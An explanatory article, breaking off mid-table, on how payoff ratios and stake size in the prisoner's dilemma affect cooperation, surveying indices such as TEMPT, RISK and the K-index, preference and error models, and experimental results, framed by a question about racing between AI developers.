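# Relative temptation and absolute stakes in the prisoner's dilemma, and what they imply for racing between AI developers

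## What do temptation and stake size mean in a prisoner's dilemma?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Economists, psychologists, political scientists and biologists have used the game for decades as a simple model of conflict between private and common interest.

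According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation, after the Second World War, are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it 100 times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier to understand for an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

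In that story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, each serves a token sentence on a lesser charge. Staying silent means cooperating with the accomplice, not the prosecutor, and confessing means defecting.

The story gives only the order in which each prisoner ranks the outcomes. This ranking is enough to create the dilemma, but we need numerical payoffs to say how large the temptation is or how high the stakes are.

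### Four payoffs and two conditions

Researchers label the payoffs with four letters, following Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah (1965). T, for temptation, is what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. R, for reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P, for punishment, is what each gets when both defect. S, for sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

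*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants played a game with T = 600, R = 500, P = 200 and S = 90, in an experimental currency later exchanged for money. Defecting pays 600 rather than 500 against a cooperator, and 200 rather than 90 against a defector. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does, so a player interested only in money need not guess what the other will do. Two such players earn 200 each, when they could have earned 500 each by cooperating.

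Rapoport and Chammah added a second condition, 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the largest combined earnings. In the example, 2R is 1,000 and T + S is 690, so the condition holds. If T were 1,000 instead, the payoffs would still be in the right order, but T + S would be 1,090. Two players who met repeatedly could then take turns exploiting each other and average 545 a round, more than the 500 they would get from steady cooperation. It would then be unclear which behaviour to call cooperation.

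Many published games fail this test. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled results from 96 prisoner's dilemma studies. Gächter and colleagues re-examined 73 of the games in its data and found 30 with payoffs in the right order but with T + S at least as large as 2R. Results about payoffs can depend on whether the sample includes such games.

In experiments, the payoffs are amounts of money, and Gächter and colleagues make no claim about how the money relates to utility, the economist's term for how much a person values an outcome overall. A player who feels guilty about exploiting a cooperator may value the 600 less than the 500.

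### Two reasons to defect and one to cooperate

The payoffs contain three differences that might sway a player.

A player who expects the other to cooperate can gain T − R by defecting, which is 100 in the example. This is temptation in the strict sense, because the player profits at the expense of someone who cooperated. A player who expects the other to defect can defect for protection, which avoids a loss of P − S, or 110. Both motives lead to the same choice, so they look alike to an observer, but a change in the payoffs can strengthen one without affecting the other.

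The remaining difference, R − P, is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which is 300 here. Neither player can secure it alone. It matters to someone who asks what would be best for the pair, and Gächter and colleagues treat it as the collective reason to cooperate.

On a blog of the LSE, the London School of Economics, Mengel illustrated the split between temptation and risk with the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it equally. A lone stealer takes everything, and if both steal, both leave with nothing. Someone who expects the other to steal loses nothing by splitting, because the result is zero either way, so P and S are equal and the need for protection disappears. The temptation is half the jackpot. (With P equal to S the show is a borderline case, since the strict definition requires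 P to be larger.)

A player who cared only about money would defect in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever the size of these three differences. The sizes can matter only because people also care about other things and weigh them against the money.

### From differences to ratios

Whether 100 is a strong temptation depends on what one compares it with, and researchers have chosen different yardsticks. Mengel's indices compare each difference with one of the two payoffs that make it up:

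- TEMPT = (T − R)/T, which is 100/600, or 0.17
- RISK = (P − S)/P, which is 110/200, or 0.55
- EFF = (R − P)/R, which is 300/500, or 0.60

In *Risk and Temptation* (2015), the working paper that preceded the article, Mengel described risk as the percentage loss from cooperating alone against a defector and temptation as the percentage gain from defecting alone against a cooperator. The description fits RISK exactly, since a player who gets 90 instead of 200 has lost 55 percent. It fits TEMPT more loosely, because the index divides the gain by T rather than R. Going from 500 to 600 is ordinarily a 20 percent gain, but TEMPT is 17 percent. Dividing by T also narrows the index's range. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) noted in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* that TEMPT must stay below 0.5 when no payoff is negative and both conditions hold. If 2R exceeds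 T + S and S is at least zero, R must be more than half of T. RISK can reach 1.

These indices are convenient for experiments because T enters only TEMPT and S enters only RISK, so an experimenter can change either payoff and move a single index. Changing R or P moves more than one. For example, raising R lowers TEMPT and raises EFF, so a rise in cooperation after such a change could come from weaker temptation or from a larger common gain.

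An older measure uses all four payoffs at once. Rapoport (1967), in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed what researchers now call the K-index:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

K is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. In the example, it is 300/510, or 0.59. A higher K means a milder conflict between private and common interest, and Rapoport meant it to predict how much cooperation a game would produce.

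Temptation and risk can go over the same denominator. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, worked with two such ratios under the names greed and fear:

- greed = (T − R)/(T − S), which is 100/510, or 0.20
- fear = (P − S)/(T − S), which is 110/510, or 0.22

Greed, fear and K always add up to 1, because the three differences together cover the whole distance from S to T. So none of the three can change without at least one of the others changing too. Greed can rise because the temptation grew or because the gain from cooperation shrank.

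A further pair of ratios takes the gain from cooperation itself as the unit. Subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection is now worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. In the example T becomes 1.33 and S becomes −0.37. The amount by which T exceeds 1 is the normalized gain, and the amount by which S falls below 0 is the normalized loss:

- normalized gain = (T − R)/(R − P), which is 100/300, or 0.33
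- normalized loss = (P − S)/(R − P), which is 110/300, or 0.37

A normalized gain of 0.33 means that defecting instead of cooperating, when the other player cooperates, raises a player's payoff by a third of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Once mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, two numbers still describe the game, the gain and the loss. K equals 1 divided by (1 + gain + loss), so it depends only on their sum, and games with the same K can differ a great deal. For example, K is 0.59 in both of the following games, where T is 600 and S is 90. With R = 590 and P = 290, TEMPT is only 0.02 and RISK is 0.69, so nearly all the pressure to defect comes from the danger of being exploited. With R = 400 and P = 100, TEMPT is 0.33 and RISK is 0.10, so the pressure comes from greed. Gächter and colleagues identify this as the index's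 main drawback and cite studies in which cooperation differed between games with equal K.

Many other indices exist. *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes* (Stivers, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compares their mathematical properties and finds that many are the same measure under different names. It sorts them into six families, which it connects with prosociality (concern for others), greed, fear and risk.

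### A bigger game and a more tempting one

One way to raise the payoffs is to multiply them all by 10, which gives T = 6,000, R = 5,000, P = 2,000 and S = 900. The gain from exploiting a cooperator rises from 100 to 1,000, the loss from being exploited from 110 to 1,100, and the gain from mutual cooperation from 300 to 3,000. Each index is a ratio, so the factor of 10 cancels. Multiplying the payoffs therefore changes only the size of the stakes and leaves every index unchanged.

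Another way is to raise only T, from 600 to 800, which gives another game from the same experiments. This triples the gain from exploiting a cooperator, from 100 to 300.

| Measure | Original game | All payoffs × 10 | Only T raised to 800 | 1,000 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPT | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| RISK | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| EFF | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
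| K-index | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Greed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Fear | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Normalized gain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Normalized loss | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Raising T more than doubles TEMPT, triples the normalized gain and lowers K from 0.59 to 0.42. RISK, EFF and the normalized loss do not change. Fear drops from 0.22 to 0.15 only because it divides the loss to a cooperator who meets a defector by the range from S to T. That loss is still 110, but the range has widened.

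Stakes and temptation can rise together. With T = 8,000, R = 5,000, P = 2,000 and S = 900, every payoff is at least ten times what it was in the original game, and TEMPT has also risen to 0.38. Someone who knew only that the prize for defecting had risen from 600 to 8,000 could not tell how much of the increase came from larger stakes and how much from greater temptation.

The table's last column adds 1,000 to every payoff, which gives T = 1,600, R = 1,500, P = 1,200 and S = 1,090. The differences between payoffs don't change, so a player still gains 100 by exploiting a cooperator. K, greed, fear and the normalized ratios stay the same because each divides one difference by another. But TEMPT falls from 0.17 to 0.06, because 100 is a much smaller share of 1,600 than of 600, and RISK and EFF also fall.

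This problem arises in experiments that pay participants a fixed fee for turning up, as many do. Gächter and colleagues warn that Mengel's indices can be safely compared across studies with different exchange rates, but that comparing them across studies with different fees requires care. The game's TEMPT value depends on whether participants think of the fee as part of their winnings or as money they already have.

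The prisoners themselves are an extreme case. If we count their outcomes as years lost, with T = 0, R = −1, P = −5 and S = −10, calculating TEMPT requires dividing by zero, even though the temptation to confess is obvious. If we instead count years of freedom out of the next twenty, T is 20, R is 19 and TEMPT is 0.05. K is 0.40 either way.

Relative temptation in Mengel's sense depends on where one chooses to put zero on the payoff scale. ("Relative" here does not refer to doing better than the other player, which is a separate motive.) In a footnote quoted by Mises Daily, the political scientist Robert Axelrod took the view that the game's payoffs need only an interval scale, like those used for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, but a rise of 20 degrees is twice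 a rise of 10 on either scale. On that view, K and the normalized ratios describe the game itself, whereas TEMPT, RISK and EFF also reflect the choice of zero.

Axelrod's view also implies that if the payoffs are utilities, multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change the game, just as measuring a length in decimetres instead of metres doesn't change the length. Stake size can affect behaviour only when the payoffs are material things such as money, and ten times the money may not be worth ten times as much to the person who receives it.

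When two rivals, such as AI developers, would both do better if both held back, a growing prize could mean that every payoff rises, or that the payoff for defecting while the other holds back rises. Does restraint become harder whenever the prize grows, or only when the payoff for defecting grows faster than the others?

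## Why would ratios matter to a player, and when would the amounts matter too?

A player who wants only its own payoff and never makes a mistake always defects in a one-shot game, however large the stakes or strong the temptation. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in a discussion paper on fairness, restate the standard result that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Repetition can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, but in a single round the payoffs can affect cooperation only if players have some other motive or make mistakes.

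### Why multiplying utilities changes nothing

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern defined utility through choices between gambles. Suppose a player can have R for certain or take a gamble that pays T with probability r and S otherwise. The gamble improves as r rises, and at some value of r the player finds the two options equally good. If T has a utility of 1 and S has a utility of 0, the utility of R is that value of r. In the original game (T = 600, R = 500, P = 200, S = 90), someone who values money in proportion to its amount gives R a utility of 410/510, or about 0.80.

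We could instead have given T a utility of 10, which would make R worth 8.0. Both sets of numbers describe the same choices between the same gambles, so nothing the player does could show that its utilities were ten times larger.

Strategic choices stay the same too. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, the expected advantage of defecting is

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

The player's best reply depends only on the sign of this expression. Multiplying the expression by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the best replies and equilibria stay the same.

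*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used scaled games to test large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots). The paper sets out two conditions for this result about games to also predict behaviour: the stated payoffs must be everything the player cares about, and the player's choices must not depend on how the numbers look. Money payoffs don't always meet the first condition. The size of the stakes can then affect choices, because other things that matter to the player, such as savings or conscience, don't grow when an experimenter multiplies the money.

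### Caring about the other player's payoff

Altruism of a simple kind leaves nothing fixed. Suppose a player's utility is its own payoff plus α times the other player's, so that α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for someone who values both payoffs equally. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth R + αR and defecting is worth T + αS. The player cooperates when

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

The numerator is what the player gives up by cooperating, and the denominator is what the other player gains. In the original game, the player gives up 100 and the other player gains 410, so the threshold is 0.24. If T is raised to 800, the player gives up 300 and the other player still gains 410, so the threshold rises to 0.73. If every payoff in the original game is multiplied by 10, the player gives up 1,000 and the other player gains 4,100, so the threshold is still 0.24.

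Unlike TEMPT, this ratio stays the same when every payoff rises by the same amount. The threshold equals the normalized gain divided by the sum of 1 and the normalized loss, so it doesn't depend on where zero is on the payoff scale.

Against a defector, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by P − S, or 110, and raises the other player's by T − P, or 400, so the threshold is 0.28. Raising T from 600 to 800 *lowers* the threshold to 0.18, because cooperating then gives the defector more. The same rise in T therefore reduces the altruism needed to cooperate if the player thinks the other has less than about a 21 percent chance of cooperating, and increases it if the player thinks the chance is higher. At a 50 percent chance, the threshold goes from 0.26 to 0.41.

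The even-odds threshold also equals (1 − K)/(1 + K), where K is Rapoport's index. Two games with the same K therefore require the same altruism from a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but they can require different amounts from a player who thinks one choice is more likely.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the same cutoffs and then considers the case where each player knows its own altruism but has only a belief about the other's. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the temptation, T − R, is larger than the loss from exploitation, P − S.

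If the loss is larger than the temptation, expecting cooperation makes a player more willing to cooperate. In Hashidate's example (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −2), a player certain that the other will cooperate needs an α of at least one third to cooperate, while a player certain that the other will defect needs an α of at least 1. If everyone's α lies between those values, the same people facing the same payoffs will all cooperate if they expect cooperation and all defect if they expect defection. In our original game, the loss of 110 is only slightly larger than the temptation of 100, so expectations would change the choices only of people whose α lies between 0.24 and 0.28.

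If the temptation is larger, expecting cooperation makes defecting more attractive, and the model has a single equilibrium. With T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, about 57 percent of Hashidate's players cooperate.

Hashidate also considers players who are unsure of their beliefs and guard against others being less altruistic than they think. In the game with T = 10, a player initially believes that 64 percent of possible partners are altruistic enough to pass the even-odds cutoff. Caution reduces that figure to 57 percent if the player's confidence in the belief is 20 on Hashidate's scale, and to 36 percent if it is 5. The figure falls below half, where Hashidate treats cooperation as lost, when confidence drops below about 10.3.

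Stake size matters again here because the formula divides a quantity measured in payoffs by the player's confidence. Doubling every payoff therefore has the same effect as halving confidence. A player with a confidence of 20 would behave like one with a confidence of 10 and no longer count as a likely cooperator, even though the payoff ratios stayed the same.

Some people may care about equality rather than the other player's payoff. In the model of inequity aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player dislikes earning less than the other (envy) and dislikes earning more (guilt), in proportion to the difference. Hashidate shows that such a player cooperates with someone certain to cooperate when the weight on guilt is at least (T − R)/(T − S), which is the greed ratio of Ahn and colleagues. Raising T therefore raises the threshold, while multiplying all the payoffs by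 the same factor leaves it unchanged, as it does with altruism. But a sufficiently altruistic player cooperates even with someone certain to defect, whereas an inequity-averse player never does, because cooperating would both lower their own payoff and leave them with less than the defector.

### A moral value that stays the same size

Now suppose cooperating is worth a fixed amount of money, m, to the player, perhaps because it avoids a bad conscience. At even odds, the expected cost of cooperating in the original game is half of 100 plus half of 110, or 105. A player with m = 150 cooperates. If we double every payoff, the cost rises to 210 and the same player defects. The player switches to defecting when the payoffs exceed about 1.4 times their original size.

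Raising only T to 800 would also change this player's mind, because the expected cost of cooperating would be 205. Someone who saw the player defect could not tell which change had caused it. This player considers how much money they give up, not how much good it does. If R and T both rise by 100, the expected cost is still 105, so the player with a fixed moral value behaves as before. But the threshold for an altruist facing a cooperator falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

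Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, bases the moral motive on how people treat each other. People in his model want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who hurt them. He scores kindness on a scale from −1 to ½, however large the payoffs are, and adds the result to the monetary payoff.

Rabin's prisoner's dilemma has T = 6X, R = 4X, P = X and S = 0, where X sets the size of the stakes. When both players expect cooperation, returning the other's kindness adds ½ more to a player's utility than betraying it, but betrayal earns an extra 2X. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if X is no more than ¼. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every X. Rabin also proves that in two-player games generally, once the stakes are large enough, the only possible outcomes are those that would be Nash equilibria if players cared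 only about money.

If we apply Rabin's formula to other prisoner's dilemmas, the condition for mutual cooperation is that T − R be no more than ½. The amount of the temptation therefore matters, as it does with a fixed m. In the model, large enough stakes rule out mutual cooperation, but Rabin attaches no real-world unit to the payoffs, so we can't tell whether the critical stake is a cent or a fortune.

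He supports the direction with an intuition about the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. He suggests that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority would accept 1 million dollars out of 10 million. He also acknowledges anecdotal evidence that people give up substantial sums to reward kindness or punish unkindness. How the stakes are divided across rounds may matter too. Rabin writes in *Fairness in Repeated Games* that players can cooperate throughout a long game with very large total payoffs if each round's stakes are small enough.

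However, the moral penalty for an act can change with the stakes. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, write utility as the sum of a moral payoff and wealth, and let both depend on the stakes. A bigger theft does more harm, and people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions. Levitt and List expect wealth to matter more relative to the moral payoff as stakes rise, but they say this need not always happen. They contrast Rabin's model, where fairness eventually stops mattering, with John Ledyard's, where stakes don't affect contributions to a common good.

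The disagreement is about how fast the moral cost of defecting grows with the payoffs. If it grows in proportion to them, scale has no effect, as with altruism. If it grows more slowly, the cost of cooperating will exceed it once the stakes are large enough. For example, suppose the moral cost, m, starts at 150 and grows with the square root of the stakes. At twice the original payoffs, m is 212, just enough to outweigh the cost of cooperating, which is 210. At three times the payoffs, m is only 260, while the cost of cooperating is 315. A moral cost that grew faster than the payoffs would make people more cooperative at high stakes.

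### Mistakes become rarer when they cost more

Selfish players might cooperate by mistake. In the logit model of choice, the probability of cooperating is

p = 1/(1 + e^(λD))

where D is the expected advantage of defecting and λ, the precision, measures how reliably the player picks the better option. At λ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As λ rises, mistakes become rarer, and costly mistakes become rare soonest. When every player uses this rule and correctly anticipates how often the others cooperate, the result is called a quantal response equilibrium.

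In the original game, D is 100p + 110(1 − p). With a precision λ of 0.01 per unit of money, selfish players cooperate 25 percent of the time. Doubling every payoff reduces the cooperation rate to 10 percent, and multiplying every payoff by 10 reduces it to less than 2 in 100,000. Raising only T to 800 in the original game reduces the rate from 25 to 19 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying λ by that factor, because only their product appears in the formula.

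Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, work through a game with T = 12, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0, in which players cooperate about 15 percent of the time at a precision of 0.4 and almost never at a precision of 4. They point out that such errors alone can never push cooperation above one half.

A precision of 0.4 also gives a predicted cooperation rate close to the 20 to 25 percent that Russell Cooper and colleagues observed in another game, with T = 10, R = 8, P = 3.5 and S = 0. But Goeree and colleagues see no reason to expect one precision to fit different participants and payment methods. The scale prediction depends on the assumption that precision stays constant when the stakes change.

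Noise makes people who would rather cooperate defect more often. Suppose an altruist with α = 0.4 thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. At the same precision of 0.01, they cooperate 64 percent of the time in the original game and more than 99 percent of the time when every payoff is ten times as large. Higher stakes make each person choose their preferred action more consistently, so a group's average cooperation rate could rise or fall depending on how many altruists it contains.

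McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested the logit model's predictions about payoff size and found little support for them. Allowing players to differ from one another improved the fit significantly. Their games were not prisoner's dilemmas, because the only equilibrium required players to choose at random. Their result casts doubt on the assumption of constant precision, but we can't infer from it what happens when one option is always better.

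Precision might adjust to the payoffs. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), it depends on how players learn. In the centipede game, for example, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the pot grow. A stronger incentive to stop early makes learning less stable, and precision falls from 0.30 to 0.23. Behaviour then changes less than it would if precision were fixed. If precision fell to a tenth of its value whenever payoffs rose tenfold, scaling the payoffs would not change behaviour.

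### Wealth, risk and survival

Risk aversion can't make a selfish player cooperate, but it can change how strongly money weighs against another motive.

Take a player who values money by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same, and who also attaches a fixed utility to cooperating. At even odds, cooperating costs

½ ln(T/R) + ½ ln(P/S)

This is 0.49 in the original game. Multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change it, but raising T to 800 increases it to 0.63. Logarithmic utility is a case of constant relative risk aversion, which means multiplying all the amounts by the same number doesn't change a person's choices between gambles. So stake size has no effect if the player counts only the payoffs of the game.

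Mengel's indices describe this player exactly, because ln(T/R) depends only on TEMPT and ln(P/S) depends only on RISK. Zero is now the point from which the player counts its money, so the position of zero no longer looks arbitrary.

Most people already have some money. If a player starts with 1,000 units and values total wealth by its logarithm, cooperating in the original game gives only 0.08 less utility than defecting, because the payoffs are small next to 1,000. The difference rises to 0.31 when the payoffs are ten times larger, and approaches 0.49 as they become much larger than the player's savings. A player who values cooperation itself at 0.2 would cooperate in the original game but defect in the larger one, while a player who values it at 0.5 would cooperate at any scale.

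For altruists, by contrast, higher stakes make cooperation easier with a trusted partner and harder with a distrusted one. Suppose both players start with 1,000 units, and each adds α times the other's logarithmic utility to its own. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 lowers the α needed to cooperate with a cooperator from 0.20 to 0.13, because an exploited partner would end up much poorer than at the original stakes. It raises the α needed to cooperate with a defector from 0.33 to 0.54, because the cooperator would bear that loss itself.

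A survival threshold can have more abrupt effects. Suppose each player is a company that will go bankrupt unless it earns at least 550 from the game. In the original game only T is enough, so mutual cooperation would bankrupt both companies, and each can survive only by exploiting the other. If every payoff doubles, R becomes 1,000 and both companies survive by cooperating, so the need to survive no longer gives either one a reason to exploit a cooperator.

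When the payoffs include losses, larger stakes can have the opposite effect. A company with reserves of 500 can survive being exploited if that costs it 100, but not if it costs 1,000. If a company cares mainly about staying in business, the effect of larger stakes depends on which outcomes would bankrupt it.

### When strategies spread by imitation

Evolutionary models leave out deliberate choice. Strategies that earn more become more common, as they would if people copied those who did well. In the simplest version, the replicator dynamics, the share x of cooperators changes at the rate

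x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors)

Multiplying every payoff by 10 makes the population change ten times as fast. Han and colleagues explain that it still follows the same path. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with random pairing, cooperation dies out with either set of payoffs, but sooner with the larger ones.

Chance complicates this in small populations. A common assumption is that a learner compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model with probability

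1/(1 + e^(−β × difference))

where β is the intensity of selection. With β = 0.01, a cooperator who meets a defector earning 100 more switches 73 percent of the time. With payoffs ten times as large, the cooperator switches almost every time. If learners also try out strategies at random now and then, weak selection lets a larger share of cooperators persist than strong selection does. β has the same role here as precision in the logit model, so a modeller who holds it fixed while multiplying the payoffs has strengthened selection.

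Some evolutionary models lack this feature. Han and colleagues cite recent theory on learners who react to their most recent payoff. In those models, when selection is strong, whether conditional cooperation can persist depends only on the order of the payoffs, not on their amounts or ratios.

The table gives the predicted effect on cooperation in a one-shot game, with precision or selection intensity held constant in the rows that mention them.

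| Assumption about the player | Every payoff multiplied by 10 | Only T raised |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only its own payoff, no errors | None: always defects | None: always defects |
| Altruism, in proportion to the other's payoff | None | Less if the player expects cooperation, more if it expects defection |
| Inequity aversion | None | Less |
| Altruism with doubt about one's own beliefs | Less | Less |
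| Fixed moral value in money, or Rabin's reciprocal kindness | Less | Less |
| Selfish, with logit errors | Less, towards zero | Less |
| Strong altruism, with logit errors | More | Depends on expectations |
| Fixed moral value, logarithmic utility of the payoffs alone | None | Less |
| Fixed moral value, logarithmic utility of total wealth | Less, up to a limit | Less |
| Survival threshold | More or less, in jumps | Changes only if T crosses the threshold |
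| Replicator dynamics | Same outcome, reached sooner | Same outcome, reached sooner |
| Imitation with chance and random experimentation | Less | Less |

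## Which payoff ratios go with cooperation in games played once?

Most of the models above predict less cooperation when T rises. Only experiments with real money can show how large the effect is, and whether people respond more to temptation, to the risk of exploitation or to the gain from mutual cooperation.

Mengel pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. RISK best explained why people cooperated more in some one-shot games than in others, while TEMPT best explained the differences among games with a fixed number of rounds against the same partner. Women cooperated more than the average man when RISK was low and less when it was high, with no difference on average.

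Mengel concluded on the LSE blog that worry about being exploited, rather than greed, usually keeps people from cooperating. She therefore expected policies that make cooperation less risky, such as information campaigns or direct transfers, to work better than policies that make defection less tempting.

The one-shot category in these data also includes games with several rounds. In the earlier working paper, Mengel grouped true one-shot games with "stranger" experiments, where people play each round with a randomly chosen partner. Strangers can't punish or reward each other later, but they can learn from earlier rounds, so someone whose first partner exploits them may trust the second one less.

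### The games behind the pooled result

Gächter and colleagues repeated Mengel's regression, which estimates how cooperation varies with each index when the other two stay the same, on the 73 one-shot and stranger games in her data. They then ran it again on games that meet the usual conditions for a prisoner's dilemma.

| Games included | Number | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) |
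| T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) |
| T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) |
| T > R > P > S but 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) |

The RISK coefficient of −0.255 means that cooperation is about 2.6 percentage points lower in a game whose RISK is 0.1 higher. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is distinguishable from zero if its absolute value is at least twice its standard error.

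Seven games have payoffs in the wrong order for a prisoner's dilemma. In some of them P equals S, so a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. In two of them S is higher than P, so cooperating is the better reply to a defector. RISK is zero or negative in all seven, meaning that cooperating carries no risk. Leaving them out cuts the RISK coefficient almost in half, so much of the apparent effect of risk came from these games.

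Excluding the 30 games in which a cooperator and a defector together earn at least as much as two cooperators shrinks the coefficient again, almost to zero. Raising S in those games protects a cooperator from loss and also makes the unequal outcome more attractive to someone who wants to maximize the pair's total earnings. Gächter and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is why RISK seems to matter more in such games.

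Mengel used the game show *Golden Balls* as an example and attributed its surprisingly high rate of cooperation to the low risk. But the show pays out the whole jackpot if at least one finalist splits, so T + S equals 2R. A finalist who expects the other to steal loses nothing by splitting, and doing so ensures that somebody gets the money. Low risk and concern for the total payout both predict splitting, so either could explain the cooperation.

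But the smaller sample can't show that risk is unimportant. With 36 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for the RISK coefficient runs from about −0.30 to 0.21, which includes both zero and Mengel's original estimate. The interval for TEMPT runs from about −1.1 to 0.1. At the central estimate, cooperation would fall by 5 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in temptation, which is a substantial effect, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

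The standard error for TEMPT nearly quadrupled, although halving the number of games would normally make it only about 1.4 times as large. A likely reason is that the second condition limits how high TEMPT can go, so the remaining games differ less in temptation and its effect is harder to estimate.

EFF is the only index with a similar coefficient in all four samples, between 0.29 and 0.44, although in the sample of 36 the coefficient is only just twice its standard error. All these estimates come from comparing experiments that differed in their instructions and procedures as well as their payoffs. If researchers who chose low-risk payoffs also happened to describe the game in friendlier terms, the estimated effect of the payoffs would include the effect of the wording.

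### Fifteen games with very different payoffs

To avoid this problem, Gächter and colleagues ran three experiments of their own with 1,993 participants in total. In the preliminary experiment, 62 students at the University of Nottingham played 15 prisoner's dilemmas that met both conditions. They learned nothing about their partner's choices until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen game.

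Cooperation ranged from 37 to 77 percent. It rose by 4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EFF, while neither RISK nor TEMPT had an effect distinguishable from zero. Three of the games had T = £12, R = £10.80 and P = £4.80, but S was £4.60, £2.40 and £0, giving RISK values of 0.04, 0.50 and 1. Cooperation in these games was 65, 68 and 55 percent respectively, with no statistically significant difference between any two.

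Raising P had a larger effect. With T = £12, R = £10.80 and S = 0, cooperation fell from 77 percent at P = £0.20 to 55 percent at £4.80 and 44 percent at £8. Gächter and colleagues count this as an effect of EFF, which fell from 0.98 to 0.26 while RISK stayed at 1.

But when S is zero, RISK is 1 whatever the value of P. The amount a cooperator loses against a defector rose from 20 pence to £8 across these games, so fear of a larger loss could also have reduced cooperation.

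Two payoff changes that lead to the same game help separate these explanations. When S falls from £4.60 to nothing, with P at £4.80, the possible loss rises from 20 pence to £4.80 and cooperation drops by 10 points. When P rises from 20 pence to £4.80, with S at zero, the possible loss rises by the same amount, but the gain from mutual cooperation also shrinks from £10.60 to £6, and cooperation drops by 22 points. The smaller gain from cooperating seems to account for at least part of the difference between the two drops, though a sample of 62 students is too small to determine how much.

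Only one pair of the 15 games differed in TEMPT alone. Cooperation was 77 percent in the less tempting game and 66 percent in the more tempting one, which is weak evidence that TEMPT affects cooperation.

### Eight games that separate the three indices

For their main experiments, Gächter and colleagues chose a low and a high value for each index and built a game for every combination. R is always 500. Game 1 is the game from the earlier examples, and game 3 is the same game with T raised to 800. The last three columns give the percentage of participants who cooperated.

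| Game | T | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
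| 5 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 7 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
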